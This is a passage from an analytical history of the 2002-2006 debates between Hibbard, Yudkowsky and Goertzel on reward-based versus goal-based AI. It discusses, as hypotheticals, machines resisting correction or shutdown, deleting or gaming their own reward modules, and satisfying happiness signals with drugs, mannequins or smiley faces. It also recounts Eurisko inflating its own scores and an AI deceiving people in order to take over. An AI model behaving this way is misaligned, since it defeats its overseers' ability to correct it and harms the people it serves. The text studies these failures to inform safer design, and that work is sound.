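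Value passes backwards along these predictions:

value of a subgoal = probability that it leads to the goal × value of the goal

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an action is worth 14.81, so an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action is worth 12.29. If the action's value falls to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35. In a mind like this, a subgoal can't persist after its purpose is gone, the way the love of the sea did in Allport's sailor. Yudkowsky did not think people work this way, and he called the human goal system a "godawful mess".

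The supergoal of Yudkowsky's AI would be "Friendliness", his word for benefiting people and not harming them. The AI would keep itself running, or make itself more intelligent, only because it expected to do more good that way.

### Learning from failure without reward

Yudkowsky argued that evolution gave animals pain and pleasure because they could not reason about their mistakes. He thought an AI could do this reasoning, so it would not need to feel pain to learn from a mistake or protect itself after an injury. Suppose an AI is crossing a room, gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It can work out that the distraction delayed it, and give less weight in future to whatever drew its attention away. If it has broken a toe, it can decide to stay off the toe, because further damage would make other rooms harder to cross.

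For a simpler AI that might be unable to examine its own thinking, Yudkowsky relied on Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much evidence should change a belief. He imagined an AI with a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, whose goal is to make a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it notices that flashes of light come before loud noises, and it becomes 80 per cent confident that flashes cause them. If they do, a flash should produce a noise 95 per cent of the time. The AI can make its own flash with the monitor. A noise has a value of 100 and a flash has a value of −1, so the expected gain from flashing is 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75. The AI flashes the monitor, but no noise follows.

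Now imagine 100 possible worlds. Flashes cause noise in 80 of them, but in 4 of those 80 this particular flash fails anyway. In the other 20 worlds flashes do nothing. The silence rules out every world in which the AI would have heard a noise, which leaves 24, and flashes cause noise in only 4 of these. The AI's confidence falls to 4/24, or about 17 per cent. One more attempt is still worthwhile, but after a second silence its confidence is about 1 per cent and it stops. (These figures leave out the small chance that real lightning strikes at the same moment.)

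For comparison, a simple reward learner starts with the same estimate of 75. Like the learner in the light, tone and juice example, it has a learning rate of 0.5, so each failure moves its estimate halfway towards −1, the penalty for a wasted flash.

| Failed flashes so far | Bayesian AI's confidence that flashes cause noise | Bayesian AI's expected gain from another flash | Reward learner's expected gain from another flash |
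|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 17% | 14.8 | 37 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.06 | 18 |
| 3 | stopped | stopped | 8.5 |
| 7 | stopped | stopped | −0.4 |

Both learners give up, as an animal would if its behaviour stopped bringing food, the Bayesian AI after two attempts and the reward learner after seven. The Bayesian AI can also be very persistent when it has reason to be. Yudkowsky considered an AI whose programmers tell it that curiosity succeeds about once in a thousand tries, and which is 98 per cent sure they are right. Its confidence would fall to 1 per cent only after 8,483 failures in a row.

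This example demonstrates well that something like reinforcement can arise in a system with no reward signal. But the AI has done much of the work before the example begins. It has already reduced its camera images to a few measures of brightness, thought of the hypothesis that flashes cause noise, and settled on 80 per cent.

### Which theory is more basic

In December 2002 Yudkowsky doubted Hibbard's claim that planning emerges from reinforcement learning, but admitted that he had not tried to work out how it might. By May 2003 both men were more definite. In his critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines, Hibbard wrote that Bayesian reasoning is important, but that intelligence also needs sensory experience, reinforcement learning and a general ability to find patterns. Yudkowsky replied the next day that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, "not the other way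 around". He compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine, and added that it also seemed mathematically impossible.

Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky on 11 May that he had never said "non-Bayesian". He also argued that the passage about the monitor gives one way to carry out reinforcement learning with Bayesian methods, which is not evidence that the first arises from the second. He added that reinforcement learning came first in evolution.

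Hibbard was right about evolution, and Yudkowsky agreed. Yudkowsky had already written that reinforcement evolved before deliberate thought, but he took this as a reason to leave reinforcement out of an AI. An engineer need not follow evolution's order. As for perpetual motion, the reward learner in the table learns without using Bayes' theorem. Yudkowsky could defend the weaker claim that such a learner succeeds only to the extent that its conclusions approximate the Bayesian ones.

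Mathematically, the two models overlap so much that neither is clearly more basic. A Bayesian planner chooses the action a with the highest expected value:

expected value of a = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

The symbol Σ means the sum over all possible outcomes, P is the probability of an outcome if the planner takes the action, and U is the utility function. If U is the discounted sum of rewards, G, then the planner is a reinforcement learner with a world model. Hutter's agent, which he built on Solomonoff's method, is such a learner. It has Bayesian beliefs and acts to gain reward, so Yudkowsky and Hibbard could each have claimed it as an example of his own theory.

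The translation does not always work in the other direction. Suppose people in one town are happy, while people in another are miserable but act happy whenever a camera is near. A utility function can score the towns differently because it can refer to the people themselves. Hibbard's recogniser has only the camera's pictures, so if these are identical it must give both towns the same reward. A planner with Yudkowsky's kind of goal could use the same recogniser as evidence about whether people were happy, and look for other evidence if it suspected acting. Whether a signal is the goal or only evidence about the goal matters more for safety than whether planning or reinforcement came first.

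### The charge of behaviourism

The December exchange had the subject line "FAI and SSSM", short for Friendly AI and the Standard Social Science Model. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had coined the latter term for the view that minds start out nearly empty and culture fills them. Hibbard had written that human values are mostly self-interest, that altruism depends largely on social pressure, and that very powerful people can escape it and become selfish again. Yudkowsky told him that this was discredited psychology, that even human altruism has far more innate structure than the behaviourists believed, and that he should read Steven Pinker's new book *The Blank Slate*.

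Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he had heard Pinker lecture on the subject in Wisconsin the year before, and that his own ideas about selfishness and altruism came largely from an earlier Pinker book, *How the Mind Works* (1997), which Yudkowsky had not read. Hibbard suspected that Yudkowsky took him for a follower of B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist who explained what animals and people do by their history of reward and punishment.

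The charge does not apply to the theory Hibbard held in 2002. Skinner refused to explain behaviour by what goes on inside the mind, and Hibbard's theory consists largely of such explanations. It includes innate values, a simulation model and an account of consciousness. Pinker himself wrote in the 1997 book that emotions set the brain's highest-level goals, which then produce the subgoals we call thinking and acting. His view of emotions is close to Hibbard's, and his view of thinking and acting as subgoals is close to the one in *Creating Friendly AI*.

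But Hibbard could have taken more from Pinker, who argued that selfish genes can produce people whose love for their children and friends is entirely sincere. On that view altruism is partly innate and doesn't disappear when someone becomes too powerful to punish. Yudkowsky was wrong to call Hibbard a behaviourist, but he had noticed that Hibbard listed rather few innate human values.

### Where morality comes from

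Yudkowsky turned this into a more precise objection. He argued that early humans lived in groups, argued about one another's motives and were not very good at lying. People trust an ally who sincerely means well more than one who is pretending, so evolution favoured sincere altruistic motives. It also favoured rationalisation, which is finding unselfish reasons for doing what suits oneself. If a person becomes intelligent or well informed enough to see through their own rationalisations, Yudkowsky wrote, "you are then left with a genuine altruist". A machine has no such ancestors, so he concluded that its makers could give it human moral complexity directly but could not expect reinforcement to produce it.

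Hibbard told Yudkowsky on 13 December that machines would develop morals as humans do, from their innate values and from their dealings with people.

Research on psychopaths offers some support to both men. Psychopaths meet the same praise and blame as everyone else while growing up, yet many feel little guilt. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair proposed that most people have an innate mechanism that makes other people's distress unpleasant to them, and that psychopaths lack it or have a weak version. He and his colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners had weaker skin responses than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress. If Blair is right, then Yudkowsky was right that social life is not enough to produce a conscience. But the mechanism Blair proposed works much like one of Hibbard's innate values, because it makes another person's pain punishing.

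Hibbard's machine would have something similar, since human unhappiness would be its negative reinforcement. It would also not need a full set of human moral feelings if it only had to serve people who already had them. The theory of learning therefore survives Yudkowsky's objection, which is a stronger argument against the hope that a single value will be enough. Many people care about fairness, honesty and keeping promises even when these make nobody happier, and a machine that learned only what pleases people would have no reason of its own to care about them.

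### Would the machine delete its own reinforcement?

Yudkowsky's most original objection concerned machines that can rewrite their own programs. He said a simple reinforcement system would "almost instantly short out" once it could do so. Hibbard first replied that Yudkowsky must be imagining a learner without a simulation model. But Yudkowsky had assumed the learner had such a model, and his argument depends on it, because a machine has to predict the effects of changing itself before it can prefer one change to another.

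Suppose engineers build a machine with a module that changes the machine's goals according to whether people smile. People smile when it plays music, so playing music becomes its goal. The machine then gains the ability to edit its own code. Looking a year ahead, it predicts that people will tire of music after 30 days and that the module will then change its goal to making soup. Keeping the module would therefore mean 30 days of playing music, and deleting it would mean 365. The machine judges both futures by its current goal of playing music, so it deletes the module. People would be happier with soup, but that goal doesn't refer to people.

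Yudkowsky called this a "flat" reinforcement system and said that it "flash-freezes itself". He thought humans find the deletion strange because they treat their moral views as opinions that might be mistaken, so they can see the point of keeping something that might change those views.

Hibbard replied that the machine would predict how each change would affect its values and avoid changes that harmed them. If the machine with the music judges futures by human happiness, it will keep the module, because it will predict that people will be happy all year with the module and for only 30 days without it. Hibbard thought this would lock the machine, and every later version of it, into serving human happiness. He added that reinforcement learning is not an optional module, because any mind that can't predict the universe perfectly will need it.

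Yudkowsky and Hibbard were describing different machines. In Yudkowsky's, reward puts goals into the machine, which then plans with those goals. In Hibbard's, the machine plans with the reward rule itself, and learning only improves its estimates of what makes people happy. Both men assumed that a planner protects whatever it uses to judge the future. Tom Everitt and colleagues analyzed this idea formally in 2016 and found that an agent has no reason to replace its utility function if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present function. An agent that judges each future by whatever goal it would have by then does have a reason, since it can give itself a goal that is easy to satisfy.

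Yudkowsky's objection therefore does not apply to Hibbard's machine as long as the machine plans with the rule. But Hibbard expected his machines to acquire derived values, and he relied on constant reinforcement to control them. If a derived value came to guide planning by itself, the machine would have a motive to protect it from further reinforcement, just as Allport's banker might well refuse a pill to cure his longing for the sea.

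Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, had already interfered with its own evaluation in a small way. It invented new rules of thumb, could modify its own code, and scored each rule by the worth of the discoveries that rule had contributed to. One rule reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to put a small part of the code where the program couldn't change it. Another rule held that the program should eliminate all machine-made rules, and fortunately it was one of the first eliminated. Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system would work for a young AI, but in the long run he wanted the AI to understand why such changes were mistakes.

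### Would its values drift?

Goertzel had the opposite worry, that an AI's values would change too easily. In *Novamente goal system*, which discusses his own AI project, Goertzel (2002) pointed to a weakness in Yudkowsky's plan. An AI that rewrites itself to stay Friendly might make a small mistake that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use that worse judgement to check its next rewrite, so the errors may add up even if no single rewrite seems to abandon the original goal.

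A hypothetical example shows how much correction matters. If each of 1,000 rewrites preserved 99.9 per cent of what the AI originally meant by Friendliness, only about 37 per cent would be left without correction (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the AI repaired half of its accumulated error after every rewrite, the error would never rise above about 0.2 per cent.

Yudkowsky took the second view. In May 2002 he wrote that anyone who sees a mind improving itself as "randomly drifting" has overlooked the forces that make it more than random drift. This is a fair answer to the idea that values change at random, but it is less convincing against Goertzel's example, in which the AI's ability to recognise its own errors is damaged. The AI needs some standard outside itself to repair that ability.

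Goertzel thought that ordering the AI never to change its concept of Friendliness would not help much. A concept gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts, and these would change as the AI learned, even if the entry for "Friendliness" stayed the same. In an essay that May, Goertzel (2002) added that minds naturally put their most abstract values at the top. Kindness to one species is a very concrete value, so he expected an AI to reorganise itself until this was no longer its supergoal. He offered little evidence for this and called it a hypothesis. He thought nobody had the mathematics to calculate the chances, which he considered "extremely high" and Yudkowsky apparently considered fairly low. Six years later, Goertzel (2008) had a new way of formalising the problem but stressed that he had not proved anything.

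Hibbard noticed that Goertzel and Yudkowsky had raised opposite objections. He accepted that no one could prove a machine's values would not drift, but asked whether any sane mother would modify her brain so that she no longer loved her children. She would refuse because she loves them now. This is Yudkowsky's own principle that a mind judges changes by its current goals. It explains why a machine would reject a change it understood, but it does not protect against a change the machine did not notice. A mother can likewise lose her love for her children through a brain disease, without choosing to.

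Hibbard's design did have an outside standard, though, in the reactions of the people around the machine. Goertzel had similarly suggested that an AI that lived among friendly humans might keep a human idea of Friendliness, because people who often talk to one another tend to keep the same meanings for their words. He didn't claim this would be enough. Such a standard works only as long as the machine keeps treating people's reactions as a check on itself.

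### If happiness was the wrong choice

Hibbard's answer about self-modification creates a new difficulty, because a machine that cannot stop serving happiness will also keep any mistake its designers made in choosing happiness. Yudkowsky asked about people with goals beyond happiness, and Hibbard replied that achieving goals makes people happy. When Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what Hibbard really wanted, Hibbard answered, "Getting what I want makes me happy."

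People are often wrong about what will make them happy. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that young academics expected tenure to make them much happier for years, but those who had received it were not noticeably happier than those who had been turned down. People also sometimes want things they expect to make them unhappy, such as knowing whether they have inherited a fatal disease. A machine that valued only their happiness would have a reason not to tell them.

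When Yudkowsky asked how the design would recover from philosophical errors by its programmers, Hibbard called this "a major issue for any design". He wrote that the real danger would come when a machine knew billions of people intimately and could dominate any public debate, so people should approach that point slowly and carefully. In May 2003, answering Yudkowsky and others, he said he thought there would be time because the first intelligent machines would need years or decades of experience to develop good judgement. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself so quickly that nobody could count on such a delay. Even with plenty of time, Hibbard's machine would have no reason to accept a correction, since by his own account it would refuse changes that harmed its values.

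*Creating Friendly AI* has a better answer. Yudkowsky first showed why an ordinary AI would resist correction. Suppose it has three supergoals and its programmers want to remove one. Its future self will pursue all three if it refuses but only two if it agrees, so refusing is better by its present supergoals.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead treat its supergoal as a hypothesis. The description in the AI's memory would be only its best guess at what "Friendliness" refers to. He called this "external reference semantics". If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. This gives the AI a reason to find out where its description is wrong, and its programmers are a good source of evidence. In another of his examples, the AI starts out 90 per cent sure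 that something is Friendly. Its confidence rises to 99.86 per cent if a programmer says that it is, and falls to 0.1 per cent if the programmer says that it isn't. According to the Alignment Forum's later summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI needs external reference semantics as soon as it can resist changes to its supergoals.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a similar idea in 2016, using a robot with an off switch. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the person decide, and the person stops only bad plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot is certain about what the person wants, and it weakens if the person makes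 mistakes.

Yudkowsky knew that his proposal could go wrong. In one of his imaginary conversations, a programmer tries to make an AI correctable by giving it the goal of making him satisfied with its goal system. The AI decides to rewire his brain so that he will be completely satisfied. It treats his approval as the goal, though he meant that approval as evidence about the goal. Yudkowsky warned that an AI whose supergoals merely became stronger or weaker in response to certain signals would have the same fault, even if its designers called those strengths "probabilities".

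Yudkowsky also thought it wrong for any generation to fix its morality permanently. In May 2003 he pointed to how barbaric the early twentieth century looked a hundred years later, and argued that a Friendly AI must be as capable of moral improvement as people are. Hibbard also wanted moral improvement, and hoped his machine would speed up the change in people's values. It might learn, for example, that tolerant people are happier, and then promote tolerance. But the machine would then be changing the people whose reactions were supposed to keep it in check, and if it found that obedient people were happier, it would have the same reason to promote obedience.

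This objection holds against even the most careful form of Hibbard's theory. A better world model would help the machine predict what makes people happy, but it would never give the machine a reason to question whether happiness was the right goal. The machine would need a different innate value to have that reason.

Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had no finished alternative. In *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI must know most of humanity well enough to separate what all people share from what varies between them before it can work out what Friendliness really means. Hibbard objected that only a superintelligent machine could do that, and that Yudkowsky had not specified which values would guide its learning until then. Yudkowsky accepted this. He called his theory "confessedly incomplete" and wrote that a finished one would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory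 information and computations that it knew how to perform. He thought a young Friendly AI should stay out of the real world until it understood more, but that if it had to act, it might as well do what its programmer told it. The programmer's instructions would then serve as its first value, and a company or a government could choose the programmer.

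## Thought experiments about what the signal would reward

If a superintelligent machine will never revise its goal, its designers have one chance to define happiness correctly. Hibbard and his critics therefore tested the definition in thought experiments. They assumed that the machine would do whatever brought it the most reward, and asked whether anyone would want the result.

### Averages and deaths

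Hibbard himself gave the first case in his column, where he warned that a machine could raise average happiness by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 9, 8 and 1 on a happiness scale from 0 to 10, their average is 6. If the third person dies, the average rises to 8.5, so the machine receives more reward without making anyone happier.

Adding up the scores would remove this motive, because the total falls from 18 to 17. But the machine could then raise the total by filling the world with barely contented people. Thirty people who each score 1 have a higher total than the original three. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion" in 1984. In 2006 Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he wanted a way of combining scores that gave the machine no motive simply to increase or decrease the number of people.

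In his 2004 paper, Hibbard also suggested that the machine keep counting people after they die, at the worst possible value. If that value is 0, the death of the third person lowers the average from 6 to about 5.7, so killing that person no longer raises it. He also suggested weighting unhappiness much more heavily than happiness, to imitate a mother who attends to the child in most need. Suppose the machine can raise either the second person from 8 to 9.5 or the third from 1 to 2, but not both. A plain average favours helping the second person. If every point below 5 counts three times, helping the third is worth 3 and helping the second only 1.5.

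The extra weight is dangerous without the rule about the dead. In the lower half of this table, each person contributes their score minus 5, tripled if the result is negative, so the three people contribute 4, 3 and −12.

| How the machine combines the scores | All three alive | Third person dead |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the living | 6 | 8.5 |
| Plain average, dead counted at 0 | 6 | 5.7 |
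| Extra weight on unhappiness, living only | −1.7 | 3.5 |
| Extra weight on unhappiness, dead counted at 0 | −1.7 | −2.7 |

The more weight a machine's reward gives to unhappiness, the more the machine gains by getting rid of an unhappy person. A mother needs no rule to stop her from raising her family's average happiness by losing a child, but Hibbard had to specify each part of her love numerically.

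Because the dead count as zeros, the zeros accumulate over time, and the machine can offset them by adding people. A newborn who will score 6 would lower the average of the two survivors alone, but raises the average that includes the dead person from about 5.7 to 5.75. The machine would also keep a dying patient alive in agony, because a score of 1 is higher than 0.

In the 2005 essay, Hibbard kept scoring the dead at the worst value and also asked machines to raise the happiness of the least happy people. If both rules are taken literally, then after the first death the least happy person is always someone nobody can help, so nothing the machine does affects its reward. Hibbard saw that inconsolably unhappy people could cause this problem, but he didn't mention the dead. A designer could easily fix it by having the machine consider the next lowest scores when the lowest can't be improved,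 but would have to notice the fault before the machine starts work.

### Being wanted, and wanting nothing for itself

Hibbard's rule about company rewards the machine when people want to be with it. The machine could earn this reward by being interesting, or by flattering people, as some chatbots have learned to do. It could also let people's friendships fade, since lonely people want company more than people with plenty of friends do. The machine's main value, human happiness, would count against this, but only if the loneliness reduced people's happiness by more than the machine's company increased it.

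The ban on self-interest has a similar gap. In May 2003 Hibbard gave the example of Hal, the computer in the film *2001*, which kills its human companions because it values its own life above theirs. But a machine without that value could still have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose it predicts that it will add 100 points of happiness to a town next year, and that its replacement would add only 60. Staying on would then produce 40 more points, which gives it a reason to stop the town from switching it off even though it places no value on its own survival. People may be better off when it resists if its estimates are right, but if it has misunderstood happiness, they can't get rid of it.

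### Pleasure drugs

On 14 May 2003, Schoon, who defended Yudkowsky's approach on SL4, wrote that a machine that followed Hibbard's rule literally might send out "nano-serotonin-reuptake-inhibiting-bliss-bots", in effect microscopic robots that work like antidepressants. Hibbard replied that brain chemicals bring short-term but not long-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this and leave people's brains alone.

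Whether that knowledge protects anyone depends on the discount factor. Imagine ten periods, which might be years. A drug gives someone a happiness of 10 in the first period and 2 in each of the other nine, while the same person without the drug has a steady 6. These are the discounted sums of reward, G:

| | Discount factor 0.3 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug that gives 10, then 2 in every later period | 10.9 | 21.0 |
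| No drug, a steady 6 | 8.6 | 39.1 |
| Drug that gives 10 in every period | 14.3 | 65.1 |

A machine with a discount factor of 0.3 gives the first drug and one with 0.9 does not, with the change at about 0.5. Hibbard's request for heavy weight on the long term therefore works against any drug whose effects turn bad. It does not work against a drug that keeps working, which the machine gives at every discount factor because it is better in every period.

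No such drug exists, and attempts to produce pleasure directly have often gone badly. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose brain electrode, implanted to treat chronic pain, also produced erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and got a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her. Hibbard could have cited her case in support, but a superintelligent machine would presumably be better at producing pleasure than doctors were in 1986.

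In June 2006, while Hibbard was arguing with Yudkowsky about the draft chapter, another SL4 member, Robin Lee Powell, wrote that a machine that had found people's pleasure centres could just leave them on. Hibbard referred him to the 2005 essay, which specifies "long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". Powell answered that the machine could keep the "satisfaction centers" on instead.

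Hibbard said that the essay drew on the difference between hedonic well-being, or pleasure, and eudaimonic well-being, or living a full and meaningful life. But the essay uses the word "eudaimonic" only when giving the title of a review by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, and misspells it there. The word also doesn't suit his proposal very well, since Ryan and Deci list life satisfaction among the usual measures of hedonic well-being, and people can be quite satisfied with lives that aren't full or meaningful.

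Hibbard's better answer was that the machine would recognise, as people do, that somebody with permanently stimulated pleasure centres does not have long-term life satisfaction. People expect to see an active life, love, meaningful work and good conversation. A drug that permanently stimulated the pleasure centres would therefore score much less than 10, and the machine would have no reason to give it.

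This defence depends on the recogniser, whereas the one about short-term and long-term happiness depended on the discount factor. The recogniser must give a low score to a person who smiles all day and sincerely says that life is wonderful. Yet the essay chose expressions of happiness as the measure because this "best values human freedom", by letting people judge their own well-being. The machine can't accept everyone's judgement and also overrule the people whose contentment comes from the wrong source.

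The machine could perhaps give more weight to what people say before they take the drug. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine took account only of what made them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. But his scheme counts a refusal only as a sign of unhappiness, which later happiness can outweigh. Suppose a man objects strongly to the permanent drug, so his happiness is 0 in the first period, but the drug then raises it to 10 in each of the next nine. With a discount factor of 0.3, the total is 4.3, compared with 8.6 for his ordinary life, so the machine does not give him the drug. With a factor of 0.9, the total is 55.1, compared with 39.1, so the machine drugs him. Giving more weight to future happiness protects people from drugs that harm them later, but it also makes the machine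 more likely to force the permanent drug on them.

Powell thought no patch would be enough, because his own morality was rich and complex and the machine had only one value. Hibbard said he was open to the possibility that the machine would need other motives.

### Mannequins

The draft regulation that Hibbard sent Yudkowsky on 29 May 2003 defined happiness by faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky answered that a pleasure drug he called "euphoride" and "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would both satisfy this definition. The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or predicted that it would lose the fight if it tried.

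Hibbard told Yudkowsky the next morning that this described a "tight stimulus-response loop" and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, would build a model of the world in which human happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. As an example, he wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

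This touching example works against Hibbard's argument. If he valued only the sound, a good recording would satisfy him. He would reject the recording because he cares about his wife and can hear in her voice how she is. Hibbard might say that his love for her grew out of simple values like the sound, as a baby's love for its mother does. Even so, as an adult he has a value that refers to the person, which the machine's reward rule lacks.

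The number of mannequins is a separate problem. Suppose the engineers get a mannequin's score down to a millionth of a happy person's. If the machine adds up the scores, a quintillion mannequins (10¹⁸) still count as much as a trillion happy people, more than a hundred times the population of the Earth. Averaging the scores removes this motive, because mannequins with such low scores would lower the average. But if the recogniser gives mannequins full marks, averaging fails too, even with the dead counted at 0, because eight billion zeros barely lower the average of a quintillion tens.

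Hibbard's 2005 rule of helping the least happy holds up better, since adding mannequins doesn't improve a miserable person's score. In 2006 he sent Yudkowsky a list of six conditions for a fair test of his ideas, including extra weight on unhappiness and counting the dead. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He dismissed it too quickly, because the way a machine combines scores can decide whether a small error in recognition is fatal. But none of the rules stops the machine from altering the miserable person's face to look happy.

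Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any grounded definition of values. If a definition refers to something a machine can sense, a critic can imagine the machine faking it. If it doesn't, as Hibbard thought was true of "Friendliness", powerful people can interpret it to suit themselves. This is a real dilemma, but showing that all the other known definitions share a flaw doesn't remove it from Hibbard's.

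### Smiley faces

In the 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with even smaller objects. If an AI with Hibbard's hard-wired recogniser had the power, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

He led up to this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. It did well even on photographs it had not seen, but no better than chance when the army tested it. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the ones without tanks on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be a legend, but a similar case is documented. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. The networks could also identify the hospital from the image, and pneumonia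 was far more common at one of them, which gave the networks a clue unrelated to the lungs. They often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on.

Hibbard protested to Yudkowsky on 5 June that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent machine, engineers could build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and tiny smiley faces would not fool it. Hibbard (2006) was blunter in his public *Reply to AIRisk*, where he accused Yudkowsky of "obvious contradictory assumptions" because the imagined AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

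This charge has a good deal of merit. To take over even one country, a machine would have to deceive people, and for that it would have to understand what they want, what they fear and what they mean by their words. It would be strange if a machine that understood people so well could not tell whether they were happy.

Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard was picturing an AI that would read its own code and hand it back if the code did the wrong thing. He objected that "the AI *is* the code", so there is nothing separate from the code to ask what the programmers meant. In May 2003 he had already warned that an AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". Training would not catch the error, he explained, because a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count, and once it can make them, people's frowns are too few to matter.

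Six days later, Yudkowsky separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program need only check whether their pixels match. Sorting them into the categories a person had in mind is harder. In his example, an AI learns from three smiles labeled good and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars labeled bad. Later it meets galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. Whether or not it counts the smiley faces as smiles, it agrees with every label its teachers gave it.

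If pictures had only four pixels, each black or white, there would be 16 possible pictures and 65,536 ways of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles. After a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 64 of these divisions still fit all the labels, and each of the other six pictures counts as a smile in exactly half of them. To classify those six, the learner must favour some divisions over others before it sees any examples. Engineers have to hope that it favours divisions similar to their own, and extra computing power doesn't guarantee that it will.

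Hibbard replied that children also learn from a limited number of examples, yet they grow up to agree almost unanimously about who is human. So the counting argument can't prove that such learning is impossible. But children share much with their teachers that the examples don't supply, including the same kind of brain.

Some later evidence favours Yudkowsky. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune took networks that classified ordinary photographs well and searched for the images that scored highest. They began with random images, altered them and kept the changes that raised the score. The resulting pictures looked to people like television static or abstract patterns, but a network labelled them as robins or cheetahs with more than 99 per cent confidence. Few people would come across such pictures by accident. The search found them because it was looking for high scores, as a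 machine planning for reward would. Recognisers have improved since then, but one that is excellent at classifying what exists now may still misclassify things that a powerful optimiser would make.

### Recognition that keeps learning

By 2006 Hibbard no longer defended the hard-wired recogniser. His 2004 paper had replaced it with a two-part design. One set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. A second set chooses the machine's actions, and is rewarded for human happiness as recognised by the first set. He made the change because technology might one day alter human bodies, and a fixed recogniser would then fail to recognise some people as people.

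In his last long message to Yudkowsky in the exchange, on 15 June 2006, Hibbard explained how this met the objection about categories. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn the human consensus if it is rewarded for agreeing with humans when it learns categories. Some cases would be doubtful, as some are between people, but a molecular smiley face would not be one of them.

This is a considerable improvement, because the old recogniser stopped learning before the machine became powerful, while the new one could learn about smiley faces as soon as one appeared. The work on fooling images suggests that such corrections help, though not always enough. Nguyen and his co-authors retrained a network for photographs to reject the strange pictures, and it became much harder to fool. But when they did the same with a simpler network that read handwritten digits, they kept finding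 new pictures that fooled it.

Yudkowsky thought that the new design only moved the problem. In his revised example, tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" replace the smiley faces and supply all the agreement that the first set of processes requires. Hibbard could again reply that a superintelligent machine would know a speaker from a person, but the machine counts agreement only from those it already recognises as people, so an early mistake can prevent its own correction. If it recognises 100 people and, through some error, 150 talking dolls as human, the dolls can outvote the people on whether dolls are human.

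There is also a conflict between the two halves of the machine. The half that acts gets more reward from a lenient recogniser than from a strict one. If people came to agree that anyone who smiles is happy, it would earn more for less work, so it has a reason to talk them into it. No speakers or dolls are necessary, and the recogniser would be reporting the human consensus quite correctly. (Hibbard later dealt formally with machines that modify people in order to please them more easily.)

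Consensus is also weakest in the cases that new technology creates. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose family fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have settled the question, because no one there could have survived in her condition. People had to work out what they thought, and they disagreed. A machine rewarded for agreement would have no consensus to learn from in such a case, and it might be better than any person at creating one.

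### Does understanding change the reward?

Hibbard kept asking Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He argued that a machine that couldn't recognise happiness would be too stupid to be a threat, and he saw no reason why one that could would do something people would obviously hate.

A machine could understand what people mean by happiness and still be rewarded for something else. Suppose it compares two plans, better housing and mannequins. Its world model predicts that the recogniser will give the housing 7 and the mannequins 9, while people would rate the housing 7 and the mannequins 0. The machine's choice depends on which pair of numbers the designers connected to its reward. A better world model would make both pairs more accurate, but it would not change which pair determines the reward.

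Hibbard had argued in May 2003, against Yudkowsky and others, that values and intelligence are independent. If they are, making a machine more intelligent will not by itself correct its values. Yet nearly all his answers about drugs and mannequins rely on the machine's intelligence for a correction that, by his own principle, could come only from its values.

But his message of 5 June 2006 can also be read more carefully, as a claim about what engineers will be able to build. On this reading, people who can make a superintelligent machine will also have excellent tools for recognising happiness, and they can put those tools into the reward rule. The first part of this claim has held up well. Language models can already explain in detail why nobody would want a galaxy of smiley faces, although no machine is close to being able to make one. Engineers can therefore try to base the reward on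 the machine's own prediction of what people would say. Hibbard had no such model in 2003, and Yudkowsky, who thought the hard part was to convey a category like "good" at all, did not describe this approach in the exchange.

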